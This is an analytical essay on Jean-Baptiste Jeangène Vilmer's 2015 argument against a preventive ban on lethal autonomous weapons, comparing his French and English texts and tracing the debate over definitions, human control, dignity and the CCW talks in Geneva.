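# Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer's 2015 essay "Terminator Ethics: Should We Ban 'Killer Robots'?"

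## The essay and the campaign it answered

*Terminator Ethics* (2015) is an essay by the French scholar Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention or supervision. Opponents call them "killer robots" and want a treaty to ban them preventively, before any army has used them. Jeangène Vilmer replies that a ban is unjustified, because no one can yet show that these weapons are unlawful by nature, and that it could backfire. He argues that states should instead restrict where the weapons operate and what they may attack.

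*Ethics & International Affairs* put the English text online on 23 March 2015, three weeks before diplomats were due in Geneva for their second round of talks on autonomous weapons. The original, *Terminator Ethics* (2014), is a seventeen-page article in the winter issue of *Politique étrangère*, the review of the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri). According to Ifri's abstract, which is blunter than the article itself, autonomous weapons pose no moral or legal problems very different from those of weapons already in use, so regulation seems preferable to prohibition.

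### The author and the Geneva talks

Jeangène Vilmer is a jurist with doctorates in political science and philosophy. He was teaching the ethics and law of war at Sciences Po in Paris when the essay came out. He had ties to the policy planning staff of the French foreign ministry, whose journal published his *Robots létaux autonomes* (2012). In that article, written while he was a researcher at McGill University's law faculty, he called lethal autonomous robots a harder problem than the drones in the news at the time, and noted that the French army was considering using autonomous robots by 2035.

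Jeangène Vilmer also wrote about drones in *Idéologie du drone* (2013), a review of the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou's book *Théorie du drone*. The review centers on whether the drone is a radical form of manhunt or merely a military means that can be used legitimately or barbarously. The second view is close to his view of autonomous weapons. He holds that the possibility of criminal use is no reason to prohibit a weapon, since any weapon can be used criminally.

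The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts or prohibits particular kinds of weapons through separate protocols. In 1995, states adopted a protocol banning blinding lasers before anyone had begun to deploy them, which makes the CCW an obvious place to seek another preventive ban. Agreement is difficult, however, because members decide by consensus, so a few unwilling governments can hold up the rest. Human Rights Watch (2016), which coordinated the campaign for a ban, counted 121 member states. They included the United States, Russia, China, Israel, South Korea and the United Kingdom, all of which were developing weapons with increasing autonomy.

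France organised and chaired the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, an informal meeting of experts held from 13 to 16 May 2014. Twenty-four national delegations and several non-governmental organisations spoke. Jeangène Vilmer draws heavily on the meeting, quoting the Japanese ambassador's statement and returning several times to remarks by the lawyer Marco Sassòli. But his essay is not a statement of French policy. The English version ends with a disclaimer that the views are his alone and not necessarily those of the foreign ministry. The French version has a similar disclaimer in a footnote, but it names no institution.

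### The campaign for a ban

The movement Jeangène Vilmer was answering was about five years old. Academics had founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. In 2010 Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, drew the UN's attention to the issue. Peter Asaro, one of the committee's founders, was still calling for a ban in 2020, in the Carnegie Council podcast interview *Robots tueurs, éthique et gouvernance*.

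In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which Human Rights Watch (2014) describes as the first major report on the topic from civil society. In April 2013, Alston's successor, Christof Heyns, submitted a report to the UN Human Rights Council, and a coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. By May 2014, the campaign had 51 member groups in 24 countries.

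Governments were slower to support a ban. Five states wanted one at the time of the first Geneva meeting, according to a news headline from that week listed in *The Ethical Autonomy Project*, the Center for a New American Security's bibliography on autonomous weapons. By November 2016 Human Rights Watch counted fourteen, including Pakistan, Egypt, Mexico and the Holy See, but none of the six states it had named as developers.

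Much of the campaign's case, and much of the reply to it, turns on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in war. IHL applies to all sides, whoever started the war and for whatever reason. Three of its rules matter most here:

- **Distinction.** Attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. The categories shift with circumstances: a civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting, and a soldier who is wounded or surrendering gains it.
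- **Proportionality.** An attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the civilian harm to be expected is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. The usual yardstick is what a reasonable commander would have done.
- **Precaution.** Attackers must take care to spare civilians, and must do everything feasible to call off a strike once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be too great.

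A tank is a lawful target under the first rule, but if it stands in a school playground, the second rule may forbid attacking it, and the third requires the attacker to check. Campaigners doubt that a machine could make such judgements reliably. Some of them also have an objection that would apply even if a machine followed all three rules. Heyns put it in its best-known form in his 2013 report, when he asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they saved lives on balance. Jeangène Vilmer deals with the two objections separately because better engineering could resolve only the first.

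### Two texts that do not quite match

The journal altered the English essay slightly for length and house style, according to a note at the foot of the text, but some of the alterations change the meaning.

| Point | French text (winter 2014) | English text (March 2015) |
|---|---|---|
| What Heyns asked for in 2013 | A moratorium | A ban |
| France's part in the May 2014 talks | Organised and chaired them | Organised them and took part |
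| Chance of consensus on "meaningful human control", the standard campaigners want for each attack | None | Little |
| Whether states would respect a preventive ban | They would not | They might not |
| Effect of a ban on civilian technology | Could affect the market for it | Could prevent its development |

The French text describes Heyns's position accurately, while the English text places him among the supporters of a ban three years too early. The Associated Press covered his 2013 report under a headline about a moratorium. In May 2014 Human Rights Watch, which had every reason to claim him as an ally, wrote only that he had "expressed serious concerns". When it later listed him among those calling for a ban, it cited a joint UN report of February 2016. A moratorium is substantially different from a ban because it stops development while states work out the rules, and leaves open whether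 they will eventually permit the weapons. Readers who have only the English text will miss that the most prominent UN figure in the debate then stood somewhere between the campaign and its critics.

The change from "would not" to "might not" matters more for the argument. In French, Jeangène Vilmer predicts that states would flout a ban, and warns that a regime nobody respects damages the law. The warning remains in the English version, but the prediction becomes only a possibility, which is easier to defend but supports his conclusion less. The claim about civilian technology, however, is stronger in the English version.

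The English version omits two passages. One, among the more practical parts of Jeangène Vilmer's case, concerns the limits of any treaty. A treaty would bind only the states that signed it, and those could enter reservations. It would not bind armed groups, which he thought probably pose the greatest threat, and inspectors would have trouble verifying compliance on the ground. He added that any attempt to base a ban on the unproven risk of weapons that do not yet exist was bound to fail.

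The other passage missing from the English essay is a concession. He wrote in French that respect for IHL depends on context and on deliberative reasoning, for which humans are better equipped than computers. He found it hard to imagine these weapons ever managing it unless a human in constant communication supplied what they lacked, in which case they would be supervised and no longer fully autonomous. He then said, as he does in English, that a machine should only have to do as well as a human. Without that earlier doubt, the English essay reads as more confident about the technology than he had been in French.

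A smaller slip in the same discussion obscures why he doubts the machines. In French he says that a machine has no knowledge of the strategic and political context needed to judge proportionality, but in English he says that it "simply could not comprehend" the evaluation. An inability to comprehend is a deeper defect than a lack of knowledge, which more data might fix. Overall, the French version is both more sceptical of the machines and more dismissive of a treaty.

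### Who took notice

Few recorded responses mention the essay by name. The editors of the journal that published it left it out of *The Ethics of Autonomous Weapon Systems (aka Killer Robots)* (2016), a collection of the journal's recent work on the subject. They chose instead Jeangène Vilmer's later report on the April 2016 talks in Geneva and an exchange between the philosopher Robert Sparrow and two critics. Since the collection was of recent work, the omission need not be a judgement on the essay. But readers who relied on the collection as a guide to the debate would not have learned that Jeangène Vilmer had argued against Sparrow.

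The Center for a New American Security lists the essay in its bibliography, under "Vilmer". The entry shows that a Washington think tank working on the same question knew of the essay, but it is not evidence of influence, because the bibliography has hundreds of entries, including short news stories. It is unclear how widely academic writers cited the essay or how French commentators received it.

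Jeangène Vilmer kept returning to the subject. Sciences humaines (2017) interviewed him on drones, "killer robots" and the ethics of war when he was director of the Institute for Strategic Research at the École militaire in Paris. In *Ethique et diplomatie des armes autonomes* (2022), he contrasted a realist ethics with an absolutist one, borrowing Raymond Aron's idea that politics is a contest between the preferable and the detestable, never between good and evil. These later pieces are not evidence that the essay influenced anyone else.

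### *Making the Case*

The fullest reply to arguments like his came in December 2016, in Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case*. Its lead writer was Bonnie Docherty, who worked for both the organisation and the Harvard clinic. She and her colleagues had answered twelve claims by critics of a ban in a May 2014 paper, and the new report expanded that to sixteen in 49 pages. Each section gives a critic's contention, a rebuttal of a sentence or two, and then a longer argument. The first eight contentions concern the dangers of the weapons, and the other eight concern the merits of a ban. The timing was tactical, since CCW members were about to decide whether to replace their informal meetings with a formal group of governmental experts, which Human Rights Watch wanted as a step towards negotiating a prohibition.

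Most of Jeangène Vilmer's main points appear among the sixteen contentions. Contention 2 is that armies could use the weapons only where they would be lawful. Contention 7 is that machines would lack the emotions that lead soldiers to commit crimes. Later contentions are that legal review of new weapons is enough protection (10), that regulation would work better than a ban (11), that a ban is premature (13), that states need a definition first (14), and that prohibition would hold back useful civilian technology (15).

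Yet *Making the Case* does not mention Jeangène Vilmer in its text or in any of its 171 notes. The critics whom Docherty and her colleagues quote are mostly American: the lawyers Michael Schmitt, Jeffrey Thurnher, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin. The resemblance is there because the two sides were reading the same things. Jeangène Vilmer cites Schmitt's 2013 reply to critics of autonomous weapons, Arkin's 2009 book on governing lethal robots and Charli Carpenter's 2013 survey of American opinion, and all three also appear in the notes to *Making the Case*.

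The report therefore responds to the arguments rather than to the essay itself, and its sixteen contentions don't fully match Vilmer's points. For example, none exactly matches his proposal to restrict the weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and anti-aircraft batteries. The closest are about confining the weapons to remote places, or to particular locations and purposes.

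The rebuttals did not end the dispute. *Warfare* (2026), published almost ten years later, cites *Making the Case* but still favors regulation because, although support for a ban continues, some states are resisting one.

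## The argument that "autonomous weapon" is poorly defined

Jeangène Vilmer begins with terminology because he thinks much of the case for a ban rests on poor definitions. In the *Ethics & International Affairs* text, he gives three reasons for the confusion: people use different terms for the weapons, the weapons do not exist yet, and nobody is clear about what "autonomy" means.

### Three sources of confusion

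"Killer robots", "lethal autonomous robots" and "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS) each have their own definition. Jeangène Vilmer prefers the last because it avoids the word "robot", which has no agreed meaning and can cover any programmable machine with sensors that reacts to its surroundings. He has more doubts about "lethal". The International Committee of the Red Cross had pointed out that whether a weapon kills depends on the context, and others complained that the word leaves out weapons that only wound people or damage property. He wonders whether those who oppose LAWS on principle would change their minds about a system that fired rubber bullets, which riot police might plausibly use.

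He sees the speculation as a bigger problem. Defenders of the weapons predict they will obey IHL better than soldiers do, opponents predict they never will, and neither side can prove its prediction. He also accuses opponents of using the uncertainty to bring existing weapons they dislike into the debate. Campaigners use neutral terms with diplomats but say "killer robots" in public, and he thinks they like the phrase mostly because it is broad enough to include mines, missiles and, above all, armed drones. He calls the resulting confusion the "Terminator Syndrome".

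That accusation does not fit Human Rights Watch, the campaign's coordinator, very well. In *Making the Case*, it states that a ban would not cover semi-autonomous weapons such as remote-controlled armed drones. It admits to concerns about drones, but says these are more about how armies use them than about the technology.

### Automated, autonomous and the loop

Jeangène Vilmer clarifies "autonomy" with a distinction from British military doctrine. An automated system performs set tasks in a controlled environment. It follows rules, so the same signal produces the same response, and operators can predict what it will do. His examples include the Phalanx, a ship's gun that the US Navy has used since 1980, and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence. He writes that they are more advanced than vending machines but work on the same model. An autonomous system decides whether and when to act in changing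 surroundings, which makes it harder to predict. He accepts that the two lie on a continuum and that one weapon might navigate autonomously but fire automatically, though only the targeting and firing matter for this debate.

He then sets out the usual scheme, which sorts weapons by where the human stands in relation to the decision to fire.

| Human's position | What the human does | Uses thought acceptable in 2015 | His examples |
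|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Decides to fire | Lethal, in attack or defence | Homing missiles, armed drones |
| On the loop | Supervises, and can interrupt the weapon | Lethal, but only in defence and against objects | Missile defences |
| Out of the loop | Nothing after activation | Non-lethal, against objects | Electronic jamming |

Vilmer says the main question about LAWS is whether it could be acceptable to use the last kind of autonomy lethally and against people. He warns that the scheme is a simplification, since control diminishes by degrees and a single weapon may switch between modes. The scheme is also hard to reconcile with his other distinction, because he uses missile defences as his standard example of an automated system and also as his example of a supervised autonomous one. If the same weapon can be both, calling it "automated" does not exclude it from the debate.

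Jeangène Vilmer defines LAWS as weapon systems that, once activated, can acquire and engage targets without human interference or supervision while adapting to a changing environment. The US government, Heyns and Human Rights Watch describe a robotic weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. He treats their wording as a summary of the same idea, but it is broader. It would cover a missile defence system that a sailor watches but need not touch, which his definition excludes because the sailor is supervising. He wants the narrower version so that nobody can group LAWS with existing technology, and he thinks supporters of the weapons who would rather have no definition are miscalculating.

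### The "false problem" of full autonomy

Jeangène Vilmer next argues that "fully" autonomous weapons are a false problem. People design, program and deploy every weapon, so none is fully independent of human beings. Full independence would require machines designed and programmed by other machines, which he considers science fiction. He says governments and manufacturers who advertise full autonomy are showing off. The British defence ministry had implied that its Taranis combat drone could choose and attack targets alone, though nobody had yet demonstrated this, and autonomy is only one setting on Samsung's SGR-A1 sentry gun, used on the Korean border.

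Jeangène Vilmer also says that no one wants a weapon that nobody controls. US policy required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A British minister had told the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control, and Japan told the 2014 Geneva meeting that it saw no need for weapons completely outside human control. He concludes that since no one will build totally autonomous weapons, the real dispute is about how much human control partly autonomous ones need.

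The conclusion is sensible, but the argument for it shifts the meaning of "fully autonomous". Campaigners use the phrase for a weapon that selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control over the individual attack, not for one that nobody designed. Even if people wrote the software years earlier, there may be no one in control when the weapon fires. As Jeangène Vilmer notices, the official assurances are weaker than they sound for the same reason. Britain held that control could take place in the programming, so a weapon operating without supervision might still count as "under human control", even though it would be a LAWS by his definition.

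Human Rights Watch takes up this point under contention 12, where critics say that control during design and deployment is enough because the weapons would behave predictably. Docherty and her colleagues doubt that the weapons would be predictable. Parts of a large program can interact in untested ways, and a weapon that learns or adapts in the field is even harder to predict. A commander who releases such a weapon has to rely on the manufacturer's forecast, but whether an attack is proportionate depends on conditions at the moment it happens. Docherty and her colleagues therefore want a human to control each attack.

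Jeangène Vilmer thinks both sides exploit the confusion. Campaigners extend the general dislike of total autonomy to every lesser kind. Some states dismiss the problem by defining LAWS as fully autonomous weapons, then saying that these would be of little use and will never be built. He quotes a 2014 policy brief in which N. Marsh, of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, warned that governments might support a ban but set the threshold for autonomy so high that it wouldn't cover any robot they wanted.

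Jeangène Vilmer says that by 2015 campaigners had responded by shifting their attention to "meaningful human control". The usual example of meaningless control is a person who presses "fire" each time a light comes on, with no other information. An operator with meaningful control takes account of the target, the context and the probable effects of the strike. Jeangène Vilmer objects that the idea is vague, like all the concepts of just war theory, and has little chance of producing the consensus that a ban would need. He lists proportionality among those concepts, which rather weakens the objection, because states made proportionality a binding rule of IHL even though it is notoriously hard to apply.

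### Whether the definition has to come first

Even if the weapons are poorly defined, states may not need a precise definition before they start to negotiate. Under contention 14, Human Rights Watch replies that a common understanding is enough to begin with, and that most governments already agreed that LAWS were weapons, were an emerging technology, and would select and engage targets without human control. Negotiators of earlier treaties settled the details last. For the 1997 landmine treaty, they started with a definition borrowed from a CCW protocol and were still debating it at the final conference. The talks on cluster munitions began with a commitment to prohibit those that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", and states decided only at the end which weapons that meant.

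Jeangène Vilmer largely accepted this history in *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (2016), his report on that year's Geneva talks. He wrote that disarmament negotiators generally settle definitions among the last things, but that LAWS were a special case because no one had any experience of them, whereas previously prohibited weapons had existed for decades and everyone knew their effects. The preventive ban on blinding lasers, which he had mentioned in 2015, is a counterexample. Human Rights Watch found that the negotiations over that ban also started with a basic definition and added the detail later. Jeangène Vilmer's better argument is that an imprecise definition might cover existing weapons, but this is a reason to word the final text carefully rather than to put off talks.

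### What Carpenter's poll asked

Jeangène Vilmer cites a poll by the political scientist Charli Carpenter to show that the public is frightened of something nobody intends to build. He reports that a majority of Americans are "firmly opposed" to totally autonomous lethal robots, but this misreads the poll. YouGov questioned 1,000 American adults in May 2013, and Carpenter's *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (2013) gives the results as 39% strongly opposed, 16% somewhat opposed, 26% in favour and 18% not sure. The 55% who were opposed therefore include people who were only somewhat opposed, and those strongly opposed were not a majority.

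Human Rights Watch gives higher figures from the same poll, 68% opposed and 48% strongly opposed, because it counts only people who expressed a view. Even so, fewer than half were strongly opposed. But Jeangène Vilmer is right about soldiers. In *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), Carpenter reported that opposition was highest among active-duty troops, and Human Rights Watch puts it at 73%.

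Jeangène Vilmer complains that PAX, a peace organisation that helped to launch the campaign, cited Carpenter's poll without the word "totally". He has a point, since Carpenter did ask about "completely autonomous" weapons. But the question first described them as robotic weapons that make targeting and firing decisions independently, "without a human in the loop". That is close to his own definition of LAWS and far from machines built by other machines, so the respondents who objected were objecting to the weapons he wanted to keep legal. The poll also doesn't support his claim that opposition to total autonomy is "unanimous", since a quarter of respondents were in favour.

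Carpenter also had some people read about "killer robots" and others about "fully autonomous weapons". She found no significant difference in their answers, which makes it harder to blame public fear on the campaign's choice of words.

In 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz published new survey data suggesting that Americans were less hostile to autonomous weapons than they had first appeared. Carpenter criticised his interpretation in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). In his reply, *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Horowitz still called her survey "path-breaking".

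### A veto without a supervisor

One of the safeguards Jeangène Vilmer proposes at the end of the essay does not fit his definition of an autonomous weapon. He says humans can keep a veto, meaning the ability to deactivate the weapon's firing function. He anticipates the objection and answers that a weapon with a veto may still be unsupervised, because being able to override a weapon is different from overseeing it.

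A power of veto is different from supervision, since a machine can have an off switch without anyone watching it. But Jeangène Vilmer justifies the veto by the duty of precaution, which includes calling off a strike that turns out to be unlawful. Someone who isn't watching is unlikely to find that out in time. So the veto can serve its purpose only if somebody supervises the weapon, which puts a human on the loop.

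He conceded as much eighteen months later, in a footnote to *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*. He wrote that a veto implies a permanent connection between human and machine, which is "counter-intuitive" because one point of autonomy is to keep working when communications fail. He therefore assumed that LAWS, if they ever existed, should and probably would be on the loop. By his 2015 definition, though, a supervised weapon is not a LAWS. One of the rules he proposed in the same article introduces a new inconsistency. It would allow LAWS only where humans cannot make the decision themselves, for example because communications have broken down, but the veto would then be unavailable too.

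### France's definition and the 2021 opinion

At the April 2016 talks, France used an even narrower definition than his. Jeangène Vilmer reported that it described lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) as mobile systems that adapt to their environment, select a target and fire lethal munitions without human intervention or validation, and that have no communication or control link with the chain of command. France said that such weapons did not exist and that armies would have no use for them, because commanders need to know what is happening and stay in control. It also dismissed "meaningful human control" as a contradiction, since a weapon under such control would not be autonomous. These conclusions follow from the definition, which counts a weapon as a LAWS only if it is beyond the control of the commanders who would use it.

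Jeangène Vilmer later helped to draft a more detailed French position as a member of the Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister. The French Defense Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021) divides the weapons into two categories:

- **LAWS** can change their own rules of operation, particularly on engaging targets, beyond the framework set for them. They can act without any assessment of the situation by commanders.
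- **Partially autonomous lethal weapon systems (PALWS)** carry out tasks that commanders assign after assessing the situation, within limits of time and space. The tasks can include identifying a target and engaging it.

The committee wants France to refuse to use, manufacture or export LAWS. It argues that they would break the chain of command, could not be relied on to comply with IHL and would violate military ethics. It accepts PALWS under certain conditions. For example, only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress, and one PALWS may not give another a mission outside the original limits unless commanders approve it. Designers must build in ways for humans to keep control, including emergency deactivation if necessary, and everyone from operators to strategic leaders needs training.

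This moves the boundary a long way from where the essay put it. Suppose a navy sends an armed drone to patrol an area of sea for six hours, unsupervised, and attack any enemy warship it finds. In 2015 that would have been a LAWS, provided the drone could adapt to changing conditions. In 2021 it could be a PALWS, because it stays within limits that commanders have set. The committee could have used a wider definition, which it quotes from a French parliamentary report of July 2020. That report defined LAWS as weapons able to choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. Jeangène Vilmer's vocabulary has changed more than his policy, since the weapons he would have allowed under restrictions in 2015 are still allowed under restrictions, though many of them now have another name.

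In *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (2021), Jeangène Vilmer accepts as legitimate the concern that France may have been rejecting something nobody had ever wanted, and thereby making the more realistic category, PALWS, respectable. He answers that the committee intended only to add some intellectual rigour, because people hear "autonomous" as all or nothing, and that PALWS are legitimate only if they meet the criteria. That may clear the committee of bad faith, but the objection is about the effect of the definition, and is much the same as the complaint he made about other governments in 2015.

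The committee is also less sure than he is that nobody wants such weapons. It cannot rule out exceptional cases in which commanders might accept a weapon overriding its limits to gain an operational advantage. It expects that terrorist groups and some states may try to acquire LAWS, and thinks someone could build them in the medium term.

### Weapons in service and the Geneva definition

The essay's claim that LAWS are "non-existent weapons" now holds better under some definitions than others. In his 2021 article, Jeangène Vilmer names several existing weapons that could count as PALWS, including the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2. Both are loitering munitions, drones that can wait over an area for a target and then crash into it. Some loitering munitions may meet his 2015 definition if their operators leave them unsupervised. But Bächle and Bareis (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous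 Weapons*, describe weapons completely beyond human control, the French extreme, as largely "a conceptual possibility".

There is less evidence about how armies use the weapons they have. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch refers to "growing reports" that weapons able to select and engage targets without human intervention are already on the battlefield. AI-assisted weapons have caused alarm in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza, Iran and the Gulf, but press coverage has called them semi-autonomous, which normally means a human still decides to fire. Outsiders may be unable to check. Horowitz pointed out in 2016, in a passage Jeangène Vilmer quotes, that a country could find it hard to tell whether even its own adversary had used an autonomous system or a remotely piloted one. The two differ in their software. So it is unclear how often armed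 forces have let a weapon choose its targets unsupervised, or whether they have done so near civilians.

So the blanket claim that autonomous weapons do not exist no longer holds, at least for weapons with the necessary capability. Jeangène Vilmer also argues that neither side can prove how well such weapons would respect international humanitarian law. That point has held up better, because there is still so little public evidence of how they behave without supervision.

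The definition now under discussion in Geneva is based on capability. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft by the CCW's group of governmental experts, defines a LAWS as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and attack a target without a human operator intervening in those steps. A weapon still counts if an operator sets the target's parameters beforehand, or if its users employ it only to destroy objects. The definition does not require the weapon to learn, rewrite its own rules or be out of contact with its commanders.

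In September 2026, hours before the experts adopted their final report, the chair said that the revised definition depends on what a system can do, according to a United Nations transcript. He said the group had declined to base it on a weapon's purpose or primary function. A weapon that picks its own targets from a category, such as tanks, falls within the definition unless personnel have themselves identified a particular formation for it to attack. On this reading, the SGR-A1 could be a LAWS even with its autonomous setting switched off. So could some of the missile defences that Jeangène Vilmer wanted to keep out, although the December draft left room to exclude certain types of system. The ICRC had urged states not to narrow the definition, which it called workable in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

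Jeangène Vilmer was right to doubt that "meaningful human control" would win general agreement. The December draft instead uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is no more precise. In September, Turkey was ready to join the consensus but stated for the record that references to control should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

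The experts adopted their report by consensus, a later United Nations (2026) transcript confirms. But in November Russia blocked formal negotiations, and states agreed only to keep talking until 2028, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. By then the lack of a working definition was no longer the main obstacle.

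## The moral and humanitarian arguments

Some opponents of LAWS think a machine should never decide to kill a person, however good the results. This objection is deontological, meaning that it is based on duties. Others are consequentialists, who judge the weapons by their effects, such as the number of civilians they kill. Jeangène Vilmer thinks the consequentialist objections are "more reasonable" and gives them most of his attention.

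### Human dignity

The English essay attributes the objection in principle to the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, most NGOs and the Vatican. They hold that letting a machine choose a target and open fire violates human dignity, and that people have a "right not to be killed by a machine".

Human Rights Watch argues under contention 6 that a machine has no judgement or compassion to bring to a grave decision. It can't understand the value of a life or the significance of losing one, so letting it decide whether to kill conflicts with the worth of the person it kills. It is also not a moral agent, so it can't be at fault. Docherty and her colleagues say that better technology would not remove these objections. They also quote a 2015 paper in which the Holy See called it immoral to use any weapon whose behaviour we cannot completely control, a standard that landmines would also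 fail.

Heyns wrote in 2013 that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should not have power over life and death. Human Rights Watch also quotes him as saying that no other consideration can justify deploying the weapons, however competent they are. That quotation omits a condition included in the French text's longer one, where Heyns says that nothing else could justify the weapons if letting them decide is wrong in principle.

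Jeangène Vilmer replies that all this begs the question. Opponents neither define dignity nor explain exactly how a machine violates it. If the target is lawful, he asks, does it matter morally whether a human or a machine kills it? He also doubts that the machine is the killer, and suggests that the killer may be the person who programmed it. The machine's autonomy is only functional, meaning that it can carry out the steps towards a goal but lacks what Kant called autonomy of the will, the capacity to give oneself rules.

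Human Rights Watch roughly defines dignity as the worth that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights ascribes to everyone. That doesn't explain why a lawful artillery barrage respects this worth and a lawful strike by a machine does not. Both sides agree that the machine is not a moral agent. Jeangène Vilmer infers that some human must be doing the killing, while Human Rights Watch infers that no one fit to make the decision is making it. They disagree about whether releasing a weapon that will choose its own targets counts as deciding to kill the people it chooses.

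### The Martens Clause

Opponents also appeal to the Martens Clause, named after a Russian delegate to the 1899 Hague conference. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause keeps people under the protection of the "laws of humanity" and the "public conscience". Jeangène Vilmer reads it as a reminder that other international norms still apply, and says it "certainly does not justify the prohibition of LAWS".

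Under contention 4, Human Rights Watch answers that the Martens Clause applies because no existing law deals specifically with autonomous weapons. It cites a US tribunal at Nuremberg, which called the clause a "legal yardstick" for such gaps. It also cites a 2015 survey as evidence of the public conscience. Of the 1,002 respondents from 54 countries, 56% opposed the weapons. But only 34% of respondents gave the most common reason for opposing them, that humans should always make life-and-death decisions.

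People who object only to the expected civilian deaths might change their minds if the weapons improved. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, therefore measures objections in principle separately. It asks respondents whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, whether autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and whether using them is morally unacceptable.

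Human Rights Watch has a better argument in the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Experts at a series of ICRC meetings largely agreed that such lasers would offend humanity and the public conscience. This shared horror helped bring about the ban, even though there was no consensus that the lasers broke the core rules of IHL. Jeangène Vilmer is probably right that the Martens Clause does not make LAWS illegal by itself. But the clause can give states a reason to ban them, and his essay is about whether they should.

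### The Hiroshima example

Jeangène Vilmer argues that the deontological position leads to absurdities. He reports that Sparrow, who does not justify the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, had to conclude that they respected their victims' dignity more than any strike by LAWS, simply because the bombers had pilots. Sparrow was answering a question from Jeangène Vilmer at a conference in Toronto on 28 March 2014, and readers have only Jeangène Vilmer's critical paraphrase of the answer.

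Even if the paraphrase is accurate, the example does little to weaken the dignity argument, because a deontologist can believe in more than one duty. Bombing a city breaks the duty not to target civilians, whether a person or a machine is flying the plane. Someone who thinks that LAWS violate dignity can still think that Hiroshima was far worse.

In *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*, Jeangène Vilmer suggested asking Heyns whether indiscriminate bombardment by humans is always preferable to a targeted strike by LAWS, even when the bombardment causes far more collateral damage. To answer, a supporter of a ban has to say how many extra civilian deaths they would accept to keep a human making the decision.

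### Respect between enemies

Sparrow published a fuller account of his objection in 2016 and summarised it the same year in *Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems and Respect in Warfare* (*Ethics & International Affairs*). He grants that machines may be able to identify lawful targets in some kinds of combat, such as anti-submarine warfare. He therefore bases his objection on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that we owe even our enemies respect as persons, which would still apply if machines identified targets correctly.

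Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, explain that Sparrow's argument draws on Nagel's view that whatever we intentionally do to a person must be aimed at him "as a subject". Sparrow thinks this relationship is missing when an autonomous weapon attacks, because in a sense nobody decides whether the target lives or dies. If instead the commander kills by means of the weapon, he says, there is a relationship, but it is disrespectful. Autonomous weapons would therefore belong with poison gas among the *mala in se*, weapons that are evil in themselves and should never be used.

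Sparrow admits that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention. People might one day see nothing wrong with sending a robot to kill someone, and he wants to entrench the present intuition before that happens. Public revulsion is therefore evidence for his argument. Jeangène Vilmer gives it much less weight. In a French passage missing from the English essay, he called the public's reaction to drones largely irrational, since a missile fired from a drone is no different from one fired from a piloted aircraft or from a cruiser 1,500 kilometres away.

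Jenkins and Purves make a similar reply to Sparrow, arguing that the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. They add that if an army may send soldiers but would kill fewer civilians by sending autonomous weapons, sending the weapons is consistent with respect.

In his rejoinder, *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), Sparrow admits that the category of evil weapons is hard to justify. Even anti-personnel mines can be harmless to civilians if an army fences and marks the minefield. In a note, he suggests that using such a weapon "will be a moral tragedy even if it saves lives". This view is easier to accept than an absolute prohibition, but it supports a ban less strongly, because a tragic choice may still be the right one.

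Jeangène Vilmer cited this exchange in *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* but did not engage with it. He wrote that from "my consequentialist perspective at least", the deontological position seemed a belief without reason. He also dismissed talk of "human dignity" as what Raymond Aron called "vague and grandiose words". That may be a fair complaint about the diplomats in Geneva, but Sparrow had given reasons that Jeangène Vilmer should have answered.

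Sparrow also criticizes consequentialists. He says in the interview that if they may assume all of a weapon's benefits and none of its drawbacks, "consequentialism plus science fiction" will justify anything. He imagines someone proposing to firebomb an enemy kindergarten because it would shorten the war, and says we should refuse even if it would save lives.

### Dignity as an argument for the weapons

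Philosophers still disagree about how, if at all, being killed by a machine differs morally from being killed by a person. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins observe in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that many people find the idea of being killed by a machine grotesque, but critics have struggled to explain why it should make a significant moral difference to a combatant.

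A scholar at Loyola University New Orleans goes further in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, arguing that dignity can sometimes require the use of LAWS. In one thought experiment, an officer fighting a just war must capture a position. The only soldiers available are likely to attack non-combatants, but the officer also has machines that can reliably tell non-combatants from fighters. Even if sending machines expresses contempt for the enemy fighters, the paper treats this as a lesser violation of dignity than failing to protect non-combatants, so the officer should send the machines. This is a good answer to the claim that dignity always rules the weapons out, but it assumes that the machines are more accurate than the soldiers, which is the point in dispute in most real cases.

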